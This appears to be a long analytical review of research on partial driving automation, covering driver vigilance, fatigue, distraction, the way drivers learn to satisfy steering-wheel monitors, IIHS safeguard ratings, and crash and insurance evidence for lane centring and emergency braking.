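Nervous beginners may watch a driver-assistance system more closely than they will after a month with it. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. They tested 30 people new to partial automation, lent them the car for six to eight weeks, and tested them again. Each participant had a motorway commute of at least 40 minutes a day, round trip. The tests took place on Interstate 15, which is straight and busy, and on a winding mountain section of Interstate 80. The table gives average response times to the buzz, in milliseconds.

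| Road and session | By hand | With automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, before practice | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight road, after practice | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Winding road, before practice | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Winding road, after practice | 434 | 479 | 45 |

People sitting in the parked car took 354 milliseconds. Before practice, driving by hand on the straight road added 77 milliseconds to that, and supervising added another 45. After practice, the extra delay from supervising fell to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but hardly changed on the winding road.

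Strayer and colleagues interpret slow responses to the buzzer as a sign that the road was taking up more attention, so the change on the straight road suggests that people paid less attention to driving once they were used to the system. They also describe this change as a fall in workload. The difference between lower workload and less attention matters for judging partial automation, because owners describe the first as a relief and critics warn that the second is dangerous. Response times to the buzzer cannot distinguish the two. In surveys during the loan period, drivers increasingly said that the system made driving less stressful and that they were comfortable letting their minds wander, so both may have happened.

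The size of the change is also uncertain. The researchers' statistical model allowed for some people being faster than others, but not for automation affecting some people more than others. Because the nearly 60,000 button presses came from only 30 people, this makes the differences look more certain than they are. Drivers' responses also became 12 milliseconds faster when they drove by hand on the straight road, perhaps because they had practised the task, and no comparison group spent the weeks in an ordinary car. Neither of the brain rhythms the researchers recorded changed significantly with automation or practice.

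### Reactions over the course of a drive

In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues divided drives in four cars into eight consecutive periods and compared reactions to a detection task in each. This can reveal changes that an average for the whole drive can hide. Reactions generally slowed over time and slowed more under automation, which the researchers call a greater vigilance decrement. Drivers responded slowest in the Volvo, and the researchers attribute the differences between cars to the design of their displays and controls.

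The drivers were probably the same people whom Lohani and colleagues had found to be equally alert with and without automation, since both experiments had 71 participants, including 25 women, in the same four car models. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a review of research up to May 2024, reports that reaction times in the four-car study did not differ overall between manual and automated driving but worsened at different rates.

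These findings are compatible because reaction times can have the same average on two drives but rise faster on one of them. Suppose a driver's reaction time rises steadily over eight periods, from 475 to 489 milliseconds when driving by hand and from 461 to 503 when supervising automation. Both drives average 482 milliseconds, so comparing the averages shows no difference. But under automation the driver starts 14 milliseconds faster and ends 14 milliseconds slower, and if the trend continued, the gap would keep growing on a longer drive.

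Arousal and vigilance are also different, and the Swedish study measured a third condition, sleepiness. A rested driver on a quiet motorway in the afternoon could have a normal heart rate and feel wide awake, but still become slower to notice things as their attention wanders from a dull task.

The decline over time is less certain than the finding about averages. Lohani and colleagues tested for an effect of time, found nothing significant, and left it out of their analysis. If the two papers describe the same drives, the decline appears in one analysis but not the other, which suggests that it is small. It may also have had little time to develop, since each drive Lohani and colleagues describe lasted 20 minutes, with a break before the next.

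Biondi and colleagues interpret slower reactions as a sign of fading vigilance, while Strayer and colleagues interpret them as a sign of closer attention to the road. Strayer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that both too much and too little arousal can affect performance on the task, and that performance alone does not show which is the cause. Closer attention is a plausible explanation for a beginner's first few minutes, because the same people also reported being more nervous. Fading vigilance is a more natural explanation for reactions that slow over the course of a drive, as the road and the system become more familiar. It is also supported by simulator work in which reactions under automation began to decline after about 40 minutes.

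### Workload across 41 studies

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. To put questionnaires, heart rates and reaction times on a common scale, they divided each difference between manual and automated driving by its standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

For workload, the combined difference was 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), where a positive figure means that driving by hand was more work. Vasta and Biondi conclude that the two ways of driving probably demand about the same mental effort. Results from real roads and simulators did not differ significantly.

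The overall figure is close to zero partly because some measures gave opposite results. People tended to rate manual driving as more work (0.23), though the difference was not statistically significant. Reaction tests indicated slightly more work under automation (−0.13), and physical measures such as heart rate showed no difference. Averaging the three assumes that they measure the same thing, and the dispute about the buzzer gives good reason to doubt that.

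Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than partial automation when studies gave them a second task in both modes (0.58), but the difference was only 0.06 without one. This suggests that partial automation feels easier mostly when people use the spare capacity for something other than watching the road. Drivers also looked away from the road more under automation, a medium-sized effect (0.51) that did not differ statistically between real roads and simulators.

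The evidence is less broad than the number of studies suggests, because three of the road studies in the review, including those by Lohani and colleagues and by Biondi and colleagues, seem to describe the same 71 people. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the workload results, so studies finding no difference were probably less likely to be published. This makes a real difference in workload even less likely. The review does not include the Swedish experiment, probably because its search terms covered workload and distraction, not sleepiness.

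Experience with automation could explain why owners describe a relief that most of these studies do not find. Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2018) had 16 people drive about 150 km on Dutch motorways in a Tesla Model S. According to Vasta and Biondi, drivers who were used to automation rated it as less work than driving by hand, while beginners noticed no difference. Drivers reacted more slowly to the detection task under automation. The two groups were small, but the pattern matches the owners' accounts better than the results from Utah, where nearly everyone tested was a beginner.

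The Utah experiments also used 2017 to 2019 model cars. A newer system that needs correcting less often would presumably save the driver more effort but also give them less reason to keep watching.

### What it would take to measure a reduction in fatigue

Some of these experiments found that people made less effort with partial automation, but none found that it left them less sleepy or less fatigued. The Swedish drivers were slightly sleepier with it. In Utah, arousal hardly changed, and video of the 30 commuters between their two tests showed no difference in signs of fatigue.

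The Swedish experiment comes closest to testing whether saved effort adds up over a day. Drivers who used automation in the afternoon used it again that night, covering 360 km with the system's help, and they drove 360 km by hand on the other day. They were no less sleepy on the night with automation, which suggests that the easier afternoon had not left them much fresher. But the drives were at least six hours apart, and at 1 or 3 in the morning the need for sleep would probably have outweighed any benefit from the afternoon.

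Like the simulator drives, most of the other road drives could show the drawbacks of automation but were far too short to show the benefit that owners describe after many hours. In the simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues, drivers rated their workload similarly with and without automation after 10 and 30 minutes, and a difference appeared only in the group that drove for 50 minutes, according to Vasta and Biondi.

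A fair test would have people drive for at least four hours, and preferably six, in the daytime after a normal night's sleep. They should be regular users of the system, because beginners may not find that it makes driving easier. Each person should make the same trip on two different days, once with partial automation and once with only adaptive cruise control, in random order. Drivers should be free to stop when they like, since one who feels fresh may skip breaks that a tired one would take.

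The most informative measurements would come at the end of the drive, when everyone leaves the motorway and drives by hand through a town. Drivers have to do this on almost every long trip, whatever system they have, and being less tired at that point would protect other people as well as themselves. The researchers could measure reactions and eye closure there without having to interpret slow responses made while the car is steering itself.

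If the difference between a person's two sleepiness ratings varies across people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the Karolinska scale, such an experiment would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of half a point. With two six-hour trips each, they would drive for 840 hours in total. That is less than twice the roughly 500 hours that the Swedish team completed, in 331 drives of about an hour and a half.

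## How drivers behave with partial automation in everyday use

In the road experiments, a researcher decided when people steered and when they supervised the automation. On ordinary trips, drivers decide for themselves, and their choice depends on the traffic, the time of day and how they feel. Studies of ordinary driving can therefore show what people do with partial automation, but they make it harder to tell how much of that behaviour the automation causes.

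### How much drivers use it, and when

The largest record concerns Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation* (LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022), by a team from the University of Michigan and General Motors, analysed data that 2,636 customers' Cadillacs transmitted over 14 months. Drivers of a quarter of the cars never used the system. It was on for 18% of the driving on roads where it could work, and for 45% of the distance when every condition for switching it on was met. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System* (LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues) covered 5,829 newer cars over ten months and found that drivers of 28% of them never used it.

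Motorways and similar roads carry about a third of American traffic, so 18% of that is about 6% of all driving. If crashes were equally common everywhere, a system that cut the crash rate by 10% wherever it was on would reduce the driver's total crashes by 0.6%. A system that raised the rate by 10% would increase the total by the same amount.

People use automation more when researchers lend them a car that has it. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, 120 people borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks each and drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both automated steering and speed control on. *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation* (Reagan, Hu and colleagues, 2019) found that volunteers had adaptive cruise control or partial automation on for 39.5% of their miles on interstates and other freeways. Some also used it a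 lot on roads where the owner's manual suggested they shouldn't. Borrowers have a new feature to try and may feel obliged to use it, so the Super Cruise figures are probably a better guide to what owners do.

Owners use partial automation selectively. In the first Super Cruise study, the odds of using the system rather than driving by hand were almost seven times as high in free-flowing traffic, about twice as high outside cities, and 45% higher at night (67% higher in the newer cars). Quiet, straight, dark roads also make people sleepy when they drive by hand, so a simple comparison would find more tired drivers with Super Cruise on than off, even if the system had no effect on tiredness.

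### One day a week by hand

Cooper and colleagues designed their study to address this problem. They filmed the 30 Utah commuters during the six to eight weeks between the two road tests, with cameras on the driver, the road and the dashboard. Each commuter drove a borrowed Tesla Model S or Model 3, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac. The researchers encouraged them to use partial automation on the motorway whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually.

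Analysts then coded that day and one other day from the same week with similar weather, 297 hours in all. They marked visible signs of sleepiness, such as yawning, heavy eyelids and a nodding head. While doing this, they covered the dashboard icons on their monitors with painter's tape so they would not know whether the automation was on.

On days when drivers could choose whether to use the automation, they had it on for about three-quarters of their motorway time. They showed more signs of fatigue with it on than on the stretches they chose to drive by hand (p = .016, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 1.6% of the time). But fatigue with automation did not differ significantly from fatigue on days when they were assigned to drive manually (p = .353).

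The two results differ because of a selection effect, which comes from when people use a system rather than from the system itself. Suppose a commuter yawns for four minutes an hour on open road and one minute an hour in dense traffic, with or without automation. Open road makes up three-quarters of the driving time, and the commuter uses automation only there. Yawning will then look four times as common with automation as without it, even though automation doesn't cause it. Days when the commuter is assigned to drive manually include both open road and traffic, so yawning averages 3.25 minutes an hour, much closer to the rate with automation but still lower. Only a comparison of whole days, with automation allowed on some and forbidden on others, would correctly find no difference.

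If automation had no effect, fatigue on the assigned days should have been about three-quarters of the way from the level on chosen manual stretches to the level with automation on. The test statistics suggest it was about halfway. Automation may therefore have made people slightly more tired, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Fatigue on the assigned days did not differ significantly from fatigue on the chosen manual stretches either (p = .368), so the study is too small to rule out a modest effect.

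Cooper and colleagues conclude that the fatigue may have more to do with when drivers choose automation than with the automation itself. They argue that whether automation tires drivers depends on what it is compared with. Videos of people asleep in moving Teslas are alarming, but nobody knows whether the same people would have fallen asleep while steering, and perhaps driven off the road. The net-benefit standard requires this comparison, which leaves open whether they would have set out that tired in an ordinary car.

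The study's conditions also limit the result. The cameras recorded only in daylight and the analysis included only motorway commuting, so the study does not cover the long or late drives on which drowsiness is most dangerous. Drivers agreed to carry no passengers and knew that a camera was watching, so they may have behaved better than usual. Only 12 of the 30 drivers were still available for filming in the eighth week.

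### A longer study of drowsy drivers

A project by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute should fill some of these gaps. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to use video of more than 230 drivers of cars with partial automation, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers want to know how often people are drowsy or distracted with the system on, how much this contributes to crashes and near crashes, and whether drivers switch the system on when they start to feel sleepy or plan to do something else. The foundation has not yet reported results.

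The last question matters most for judging partial automation. If drivers turn the system on once they are already drowsy, it may correct lapses that would otherwise have sent them off the road, or it may lead them to keep driving instead of stopping. The project can find out how often drowsy drivers turn the system on. But its main comparison is between driving with the system on and driving with it available but off, a comparison that proved misleading in Utah. The researchers will have to match the two by road, traffic, time of day and length of trip.

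LeBlanc and colleagues matched thousands of drives with and without Super Cruise by the same cars over the same stretches of road at similar times. In the first study, hard braking was 1.7 times as likely without Super Cruise as with it. But the analysis left out braking after the system disengaged, which is when a driver would be correcting its mistakes. The researchers also couldn't match drives by whether the driver was in a hurry or half asleep.

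Even 230 drivers will have few serious crashes. If each drove 15,000 miles in 18 months, they would cover about 3.5 million miles. At the average rate in Goodall's data, they would have around 70 crashes, most of them minor. About six might involve drowsiness, and perhaps one of those would happen with the system on. So the project will have to rely on near crashes and on how sleepy drivers look, rather than on crashes.

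### Distraction and hands off the wheel

Researchers have studied distraction more than drowsiness, partly because a phone in the hand is easier to see on video than fatigue. Their findings conflict. NHTSA's study of 120 people who borrowed cars found no relation between using the features and doing things unrelated to driving, but Dunn, Dingus and colleagues (2021) found that drivers were more likely to do such things with automation on. Cooper and colleagues report that Dunn and Dingus's team used data from two naturalistic studies, which included cars with only one of the two features, and suggested that people start out cautious but become more willing to look away as they get used to the system.

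In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, and followed them over a month. They coded video of the participants driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The first update kept the steering on through places where it used to drop out, and the second made the reminders to hold the wheel more urgent, with red icons and repeated tones. The table gives the share of time drivers spent on tasks that took their hands and eyes, such as holding a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

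| Drivers and period | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted by hand | Distracted with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Before the updates, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After the steering update, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% |
| After the steering update, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% |
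| After both updates, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, drivers in the two earlier groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, and later they were more distracted, which fits the idea that people grow bolder. But drivers hardly used Pilot Assist. In weeks 3 and 4, the ten people who drove after the steering update used it for a total of 0.6 hours, so the 24.7% of that time they spent distracted was about nine minutes, nearly all of it on things like eating and grooming.

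IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the last two weeks, but the hours and percentages in the table imply that over the whole month the two earlier groups were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist, compared with 14% and 12% when driving by hand.

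The most striking figure from this research also comes from a small sample. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten Volvo drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis of the same ten people, the odds were about 17 times those of manual driving in the same two weeks, and about ten times those at the start of the month. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their hour with Pilot Assist, or less than four minutes. A change that large may well be real, but one or two people could account for it.

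The group that drove after both updates provides much better evidence, because its nine drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. They were distracted about a third of the time with it and about a sixth of the time when driving manually. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of distraction were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 1.34 times as high in the last two. Only the first figure is statistically significant. The drivers spent less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist typing or scrolling on a phone.

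The software probably does not explain why these nine drivers were different. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on motorways, and their new training stressed the system's benefits. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest in the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead people to relax sooner.

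The Volvo drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist and had no assigned manual days, so selection could explain part of the gap. For example, a driver might wait for a clear stretch to switch on Pilot Assist and eat, which would move the eating to an easier road without increasing it. In Utah, drivers texted more with automation than on stretches they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on assigned manual days. Listening to the radio was the only activity more common with automation than in both kinds of manual driving. The commuters handled their phones more with every week they had the car, whether or not the automation was on.

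Partial automation probably still increases distraction somewhat. Reagan and colleagues cite several field studies in which drivers spent more time looking down or inside the car with it on, and the review by Vasta and Biondi found a medium-sized effect of the same kind. Automating steering seems to increase distraction more than automating speed, since a driver who still has to steer cannot look away for long. In Reagan, Teoh and colleagues' *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), people using adaptive cruise control alone were no more likely to be distracted than when driving by hand. The 2024 analysis found the same for those ten drivers, but each of the other two groups was more distracted with adaptive cruise control than by hand in one half of the month. Even so, the nine people who drove after both updates were distracted about 18% of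 the time with adaptive cruise control, compared with about a third of the time with Pilot Assist.

### What drivers learn from reminders

A steering-wheel sensor detects the driver only if the wheel moves, so it can miss a hand resting on the wheel. An eye-tracking camera comes closer to measuring attention, but it cannot detect whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people adapt to being monitored. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through force on the wheel. Its warnings began with a silent message and a flashing blue light on the central screen for up to 15 seconds, then added tones. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot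 for the rest of the trip.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. Nearly all ended at the silent stage, after three seconds on average. Over the month, the rate of these early alerts rose by 26%, while the rate of alerts that went past that stage fell by 64%. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the system before its alerts became unpleasant. Around the early alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and drivers looked away more and did more things unrelated to driving.

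Drivers usually silenced the alerts by nudging the wheel or turning one of the small dials on it. In 126 cases they moved the wheel with something other than their hands, such as a knee. IIHS president David Harkey says that if a car trains people to think that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do just that.

The sensor's errors probably encouraged this. At least one hand was already on the wheel in 52% of the early alerts for which the video showed the driver's hands, and at the start of eight of the nine lockouts with usable video. Drivers who are warned while holding the wheel have good reason to treat warnings as a nuisance. In Utah, where most of the cars also measured force on the wheel, warnings became more frequent over the weeks too, and some drivers got nearly two a minute.

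Quick nudges do not necessarily make drivers less safe than they were at the start of the month. If a driver has three seconds to respond to a dangerous error by the system, someone who looks away for 20 seconds three times an hour will miss errors that begin in the first 17 seconds of each lapse, or 51 seconds an hour. Someone who looks away for five seconds 12 times an hour is inattentive for the same total time, but will miss only errors that begin during 24 of those seconds. In this example, the five-second lapses are safer unless there are more than 25 an hour. Mueller and colleagues did not measure how often drivers looked away between alerts, so their data cannot show whether the drivers did so often enough to be less safe. IIHS also notes that longer lapses are more dangerous and that frequent short ones eventually leave little real supervision between them.

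Super Cruise monitors the driver's eyes with a camera, which at least trains the right habit, since the driver has to look at the road to stop the alert. In both field studies, drivers got a reminder in about half of the periods when the system was on, and responded to about nine in ten reminders before it escalated. In the first study, reminders were no more frequent on longer trips. This is mildly reassuring about declining attention, although a sleepy driver with open eyes may not trigger a reminder.

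Some drivers still let Super Cruise's requests to take over escalate until the system locks them out. In the first study, almost a third of the cars that used it locked the driver out at least once in 14 months. In the newer cars, about 2% of the requests led to a lockout, or roughly one lockout every 540 miles. In 19 cases the car stopped in its lane, which is hazardous on a busy road but usually less dangerous than continuing with nobody supervising.

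Requests to take over also bring the driver back into the task. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied 14 people who each drove a Super Cruise Cadillac for a month (*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*). Over 5,514 miles with the system on, it handed back control 265 times, or about once every 21 miles, which is roughly 20 minutes at highway speed. A driver who has to steer that often is less likely to develop passive fatigue than one who never has to, so a system that could run for hours without help would depend even more on its reminders.

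None of this shows how attentive the same drivers would have been with weaker reminders or none. Carmakers could find out cheaply because they already change reminders through software updates. They could send an earlier or louder version to a random half of their cars and compare how long drivers in each half look away from the road.

### Ratings for safeguards

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024, covering 14 systems from nine carmakers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. IIHS (2024) describes the test procedure, which covers partial automation on motorways.

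To do well, a system must detect when the driver's eyes are off the road or hands are not ready to steer. Engineers tested this by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, and holding a phone-sized foam block. Within 10 seconds of a lapse in attention, the car must give two types of alert at once, such as a sound and a message. Within 20 seconds it must add another or start slowing down, and within 35 seconds it must start slowing if it hasn't already. It must then call for help and prevent the automation from restarting on that drive. At 70 mph, a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

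Seven of the 14 systems did not give two types of alert even within 15 seconds. Lexus's Teammate, the only system rated acceptable, began its alerts after four seconds and started slowing after 16. No system met every requirement for monitoring the driver, and only General Motors' system met all those for emergencies. Among other requirements, a system should not work when seat belts are unfastened or automatic emergency braking is off, and it should let the driver steer within the lane without switching itself off.

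A system can monitor drivers well and still get a poor overall grade. Ford's systems met all the requirements for attention reminders and came very close to meeting all those for monitoring, but were still rated poor overall. For someone who mainly worries about dozing off, the separate scores for monitoring, reminders and emergency procedures are more useful than the overall grade.

At least one system did well in each category, so carmakers already knew how to build every safeguard IIHS asked for, and IIHS said some fixes might need only a software update. The institute expected rapid improvement but does not appear to have published a second round of ratings. The safeguards also do not count towards its main awards. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the requirements as crash tests, headlights and front crash prevention. The redesigned Tesla Model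 Y won the higher award in September 2026. IIHS gave poor ratings to the safeguards in both Tesla systems it assessed in 2024, but it tested them in a Model 3 running software from before a December 2023 recall, so the ratings may no longer describe the cars on sale.

The institute's view of the underlying technology has not changed. In June 2026 Jessica Jermakian, its senior vice president of vehicle research, told Motor1 of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (*The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*).

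## Crash and insurance records of cars with partial automation

IIHS uses police crash reports and insurance claims to support its view that adaptive cruise control and lane centring bring no safety benefit. Lennox, Scully and colleagues write in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* that earlier researchers relied mostly on proxies for crash risk, such as driver attention. Crash records measure crashes directly, but police and insurers rarely know whether the automation was on at the time. Researchers therefore compare cars that have partial automation with similar cars that lack it, and then must work out whether the system explains any difference.

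### Nissan and BMW cars in 17 states

Cicchino (2024) made this comparison for IIHS in *Convenience or safety system?*, using Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. The carmakers told her which features each car had. She matched the cars to police reports of crashes in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022 and estimated their mileage from odometer readings.

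She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent. These were rear-end crashes in which the study car hit the vehicle ahead, and lane departures in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way. She left out lane departures that began with a deliberate manoeuvre such as changing lanes or merging. Her statistical model adjusted for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex.

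The cars with partial automation also had crash avoidance systems, so she compared them with cars that had only crash avoidance systems, which are the realistic alternative for most buyers now. In December 2026 IIHS reported that carmakers had reached the final milestone of their voluntary commitment to install automatic emergency braking.

The table gives her rate ratios, meaning the crash rate of cars with partial automation divided by the rate of cars with crash avoidance alone. A ratio below 1 means a lower crash rate with partial automation. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

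| Car and type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | no significant difference |

On motorways, Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 25% fewer lane departures than Rogues with lane departure prevention alone. Both results are borderline statistically significant. Taken alone, they suggest that partial automation prevents about a quarter of the crashes that crash avoidance systems do not prevent.

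For BMWs the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance, because the cars with partial automation had only 72 lane departures on motorways. Cicchino did not analyse BMW's rear-end crashes, where she could not have separated the effect of the automation from that of the emergency brake. BMW gave cars with adaptive cruise control a better brake that worked at any speed, while the basic version on some models worked only up to 35 mph.

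### Why the slow roads undermine the motorway result

Cicchino repeated the analysis on slow roads as a check, because ProPILOT's lane centring does not work below 37 mph unless the car is following another vehicle, and drivers use such systems far less on local roads. If the system were preventing crashes, the reduction should have been clear on motorways and small or absent on slow roads. But Rogues with ProPILOT had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on slow roads, a bigger reduction than on motorways. Something other than the automation probably lowered the crash rate on slow roads, and could have done so on motorways too.

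The reductions are also too large for the system to be a likely cause, because it can prevent crashes only while it is on. To cut rear-end crashes on slow roads by 43%, ProPILOT would have to be on in at least 43% of the situations that lead to them, even if it prevented every one. On motorways, a system that prevented half of these crashes while on would have to be on for about 52% of the driving to cut them by 26%. Cicchino did not know how often Rogue owners used ProPILOT, but Cadillac owners had Super Cruise on for only 18% of their driving on roads where it could work.

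Better headlights are one likely explanation. IIHS rated the headlights on Rogues of those years poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and it found from Nissan's marketing material that cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better ones. After dark, cars with ProPILOT had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than cars with only lane departure prevention, while the unadjusted daytime rates differed by only 12%. Better headlights cut single-vehicle night crashes by about 15%, so they would explain only part of the night-time gap. Chance may explain some of the rest, since cars with ProPILOT had only 21 crashes in the night-time comparison.

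If lane centring prevented crashes by catching drowsy drivers as they drifted, it would also reduce crashes mostly at night. The BMW figures do not support this explanation. BMWs with partial automation had unadjusted lane departure rates 14% lower by day and 17% lower by night, and neither difference was significant after adjustment. Headlights cannot explain much of the gap in rear-end crashes either, because drivers can see the tail lights ahead.

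The owners may also have differed, since people who paid extra for ProPILOT may have been more careful drivers. Cicchino adjusted for age and sex, which made a large difference. Compared with drivers aged 25 to 64, those under 25 had about two and a half times the rear-end crash rate, and those 65 and over had half the rate. Temperament and driving habits could matter as much, but she had no data on them.

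The slow-road check is a good reason not to take the motorway ratio of 0.74 at face value, but it does not prove that ProPILOT had no effect. Cicchino could not split mileage by type of road, so she calculated each rate by dividing crashes on one kind of road by miles driven on all roads. As an invented example, if owners with ProPILOT did 35% of their driving on motorways and 30% on slow roads, while owners without it did 28% and 40%, the rear-end crash ratios per mile driven on each kind of road would be 0.59 on motorways and 0.76 on slow roads. The benefit would then be larger on motorways, as expected if the system works. A difference in this direction is plausible because people who drive a lot on motorways have the most reason to buy the system. The confidence intervals for the two rear-end ratios also overlap widely, so the difference between the roads could be chance.

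### What insurance claims add

*2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021), by IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), covers insurance claims for BMWs and Minis from the same years. The data spans about 8 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). The table shows how claim rates for cars with the features differed from those of similar cars with none of them.

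| Features | Damage to others' property | Damage to own car | Injuries to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and warnings | −12.8% | −7.0% | −18.9% |
| The same with adaptive cruise control | −24.7% | −6.7% | −25.9% |
| The same with adaptive cruise control and lane centring | −25.0% | −8.6% | −31.0% |

The reduction in claims for damage to others' property was nearly twice as large for cars with adaptive cruise control, but these cars also had the better emergency brake. Adding lane centring changed the reduction by only 0.3 percentage points. The other two columns show slightly larger gains from lane centring, but none was statistically significant.

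Lane centring could still have lowered or raised these claims by about 15%. The 24.7% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 13.0% to 34.8%, because less than 1% of the insured years came from cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane centring.

For the Nissan Rogue, HLDI found 8% fewer property damage claims with emergency braking and no further reduction with adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT, according to IIHS. Cicchino found a much larger difference between Rogues with and without ProPILOT. Insurance claims include many parking-lot bumps that are never reported to police, which makes any effect on more serious crashes harder to see. HLDI also adjusted its BMW figures for more differences between owners than Cicchino did, including marital status, insurance risk and the number of vehicles in their area. If it did the same for the Rogue, comparing more similar owners may have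 removed part of ProPILOT's apparent advantage.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". The records support this in that nobody has shown a safety benefit. Unlike those features, however, partial automation steers the car, and the records are too imprecise to exclude a modest increase in crashes.

### Emergency braking often fails but still halves rear-end crashes

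The evidence for automatic emergency braking is far stronger. The newest large estimates come from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which pools data from carmakers and NHTSA. Nine carmakers reported which features they had installed in 98 million cars of model years 2015 to 2023, and MITRE, the independent organisation that runs the partnership, linked these records to police reports from 16 states.

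Cars with emergency braking were 49.1% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead, with a 95% interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for those with serious or fatal injuries. The systems have also improved, with the reduction in all rear-end crashes rising from 45.5% for model years 2015–2017 to 51.6% for 2021–2023.

PARTS did not have the mileage of every car, so it used crashes in which the car was struck from behind as a stand-in for how much it had driven. Emergency braking should not affect how often other people run into the car, so the calculation was

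*crash ratio = (times striking ÷ times struck, with the feature) ÷ (times striking ÷ times struck, without it)*

If cars without emergency braking strike another vehicle 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with it do so 51 times for every 100, the ratio of the two rates is 0.51, a 49% reduction. This method is called quasi-induced exposure.

Estimating how far cars were driven from how often they were struck from behind may make a flawed system look better than it is. A car that brakes hard for a hazard that is not there may be struck more often, so it would appear to have driven further than it did. The error would probably be small. If false braking made cars 5% more likely to be struck, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 47% instead of 49%. Cicchino used mileage, which avoids this problem, and also estimated that emergency braking cut rear-end crashes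 by 49%, though only for Rogues on motorways.

Automatic emergency braking prevents half of rear-end crashes, but it works less well in bad weather, and the version that detects pedestrians reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by only 8.5%. According to Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026), AAA tested emergency braking at junctions in four 2026 models. All four avoided a crash in the standard left-turn test, but three crashed when another car turned into their path.

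Requiring emergency braking to be perfect would mean taking it off the road because of these failures, and rear-end crashes by the cars that have it would roughly double. Hardly anyone wants that, which suggests that people already judge this feature by its net benefit. They can accept its misses easily because the driver is still steering and expects to brake, so a missed hazard usually leaves the driver no worse off than in a car without the feature. But lane centring that follows the wrong line creates a new danger, possibly while the driver is looking elsewhere. This is a reason to require evidence that partial automation also has a net safety benefit, but not to hold it to a different standard.

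### The most that partial automation could prevent

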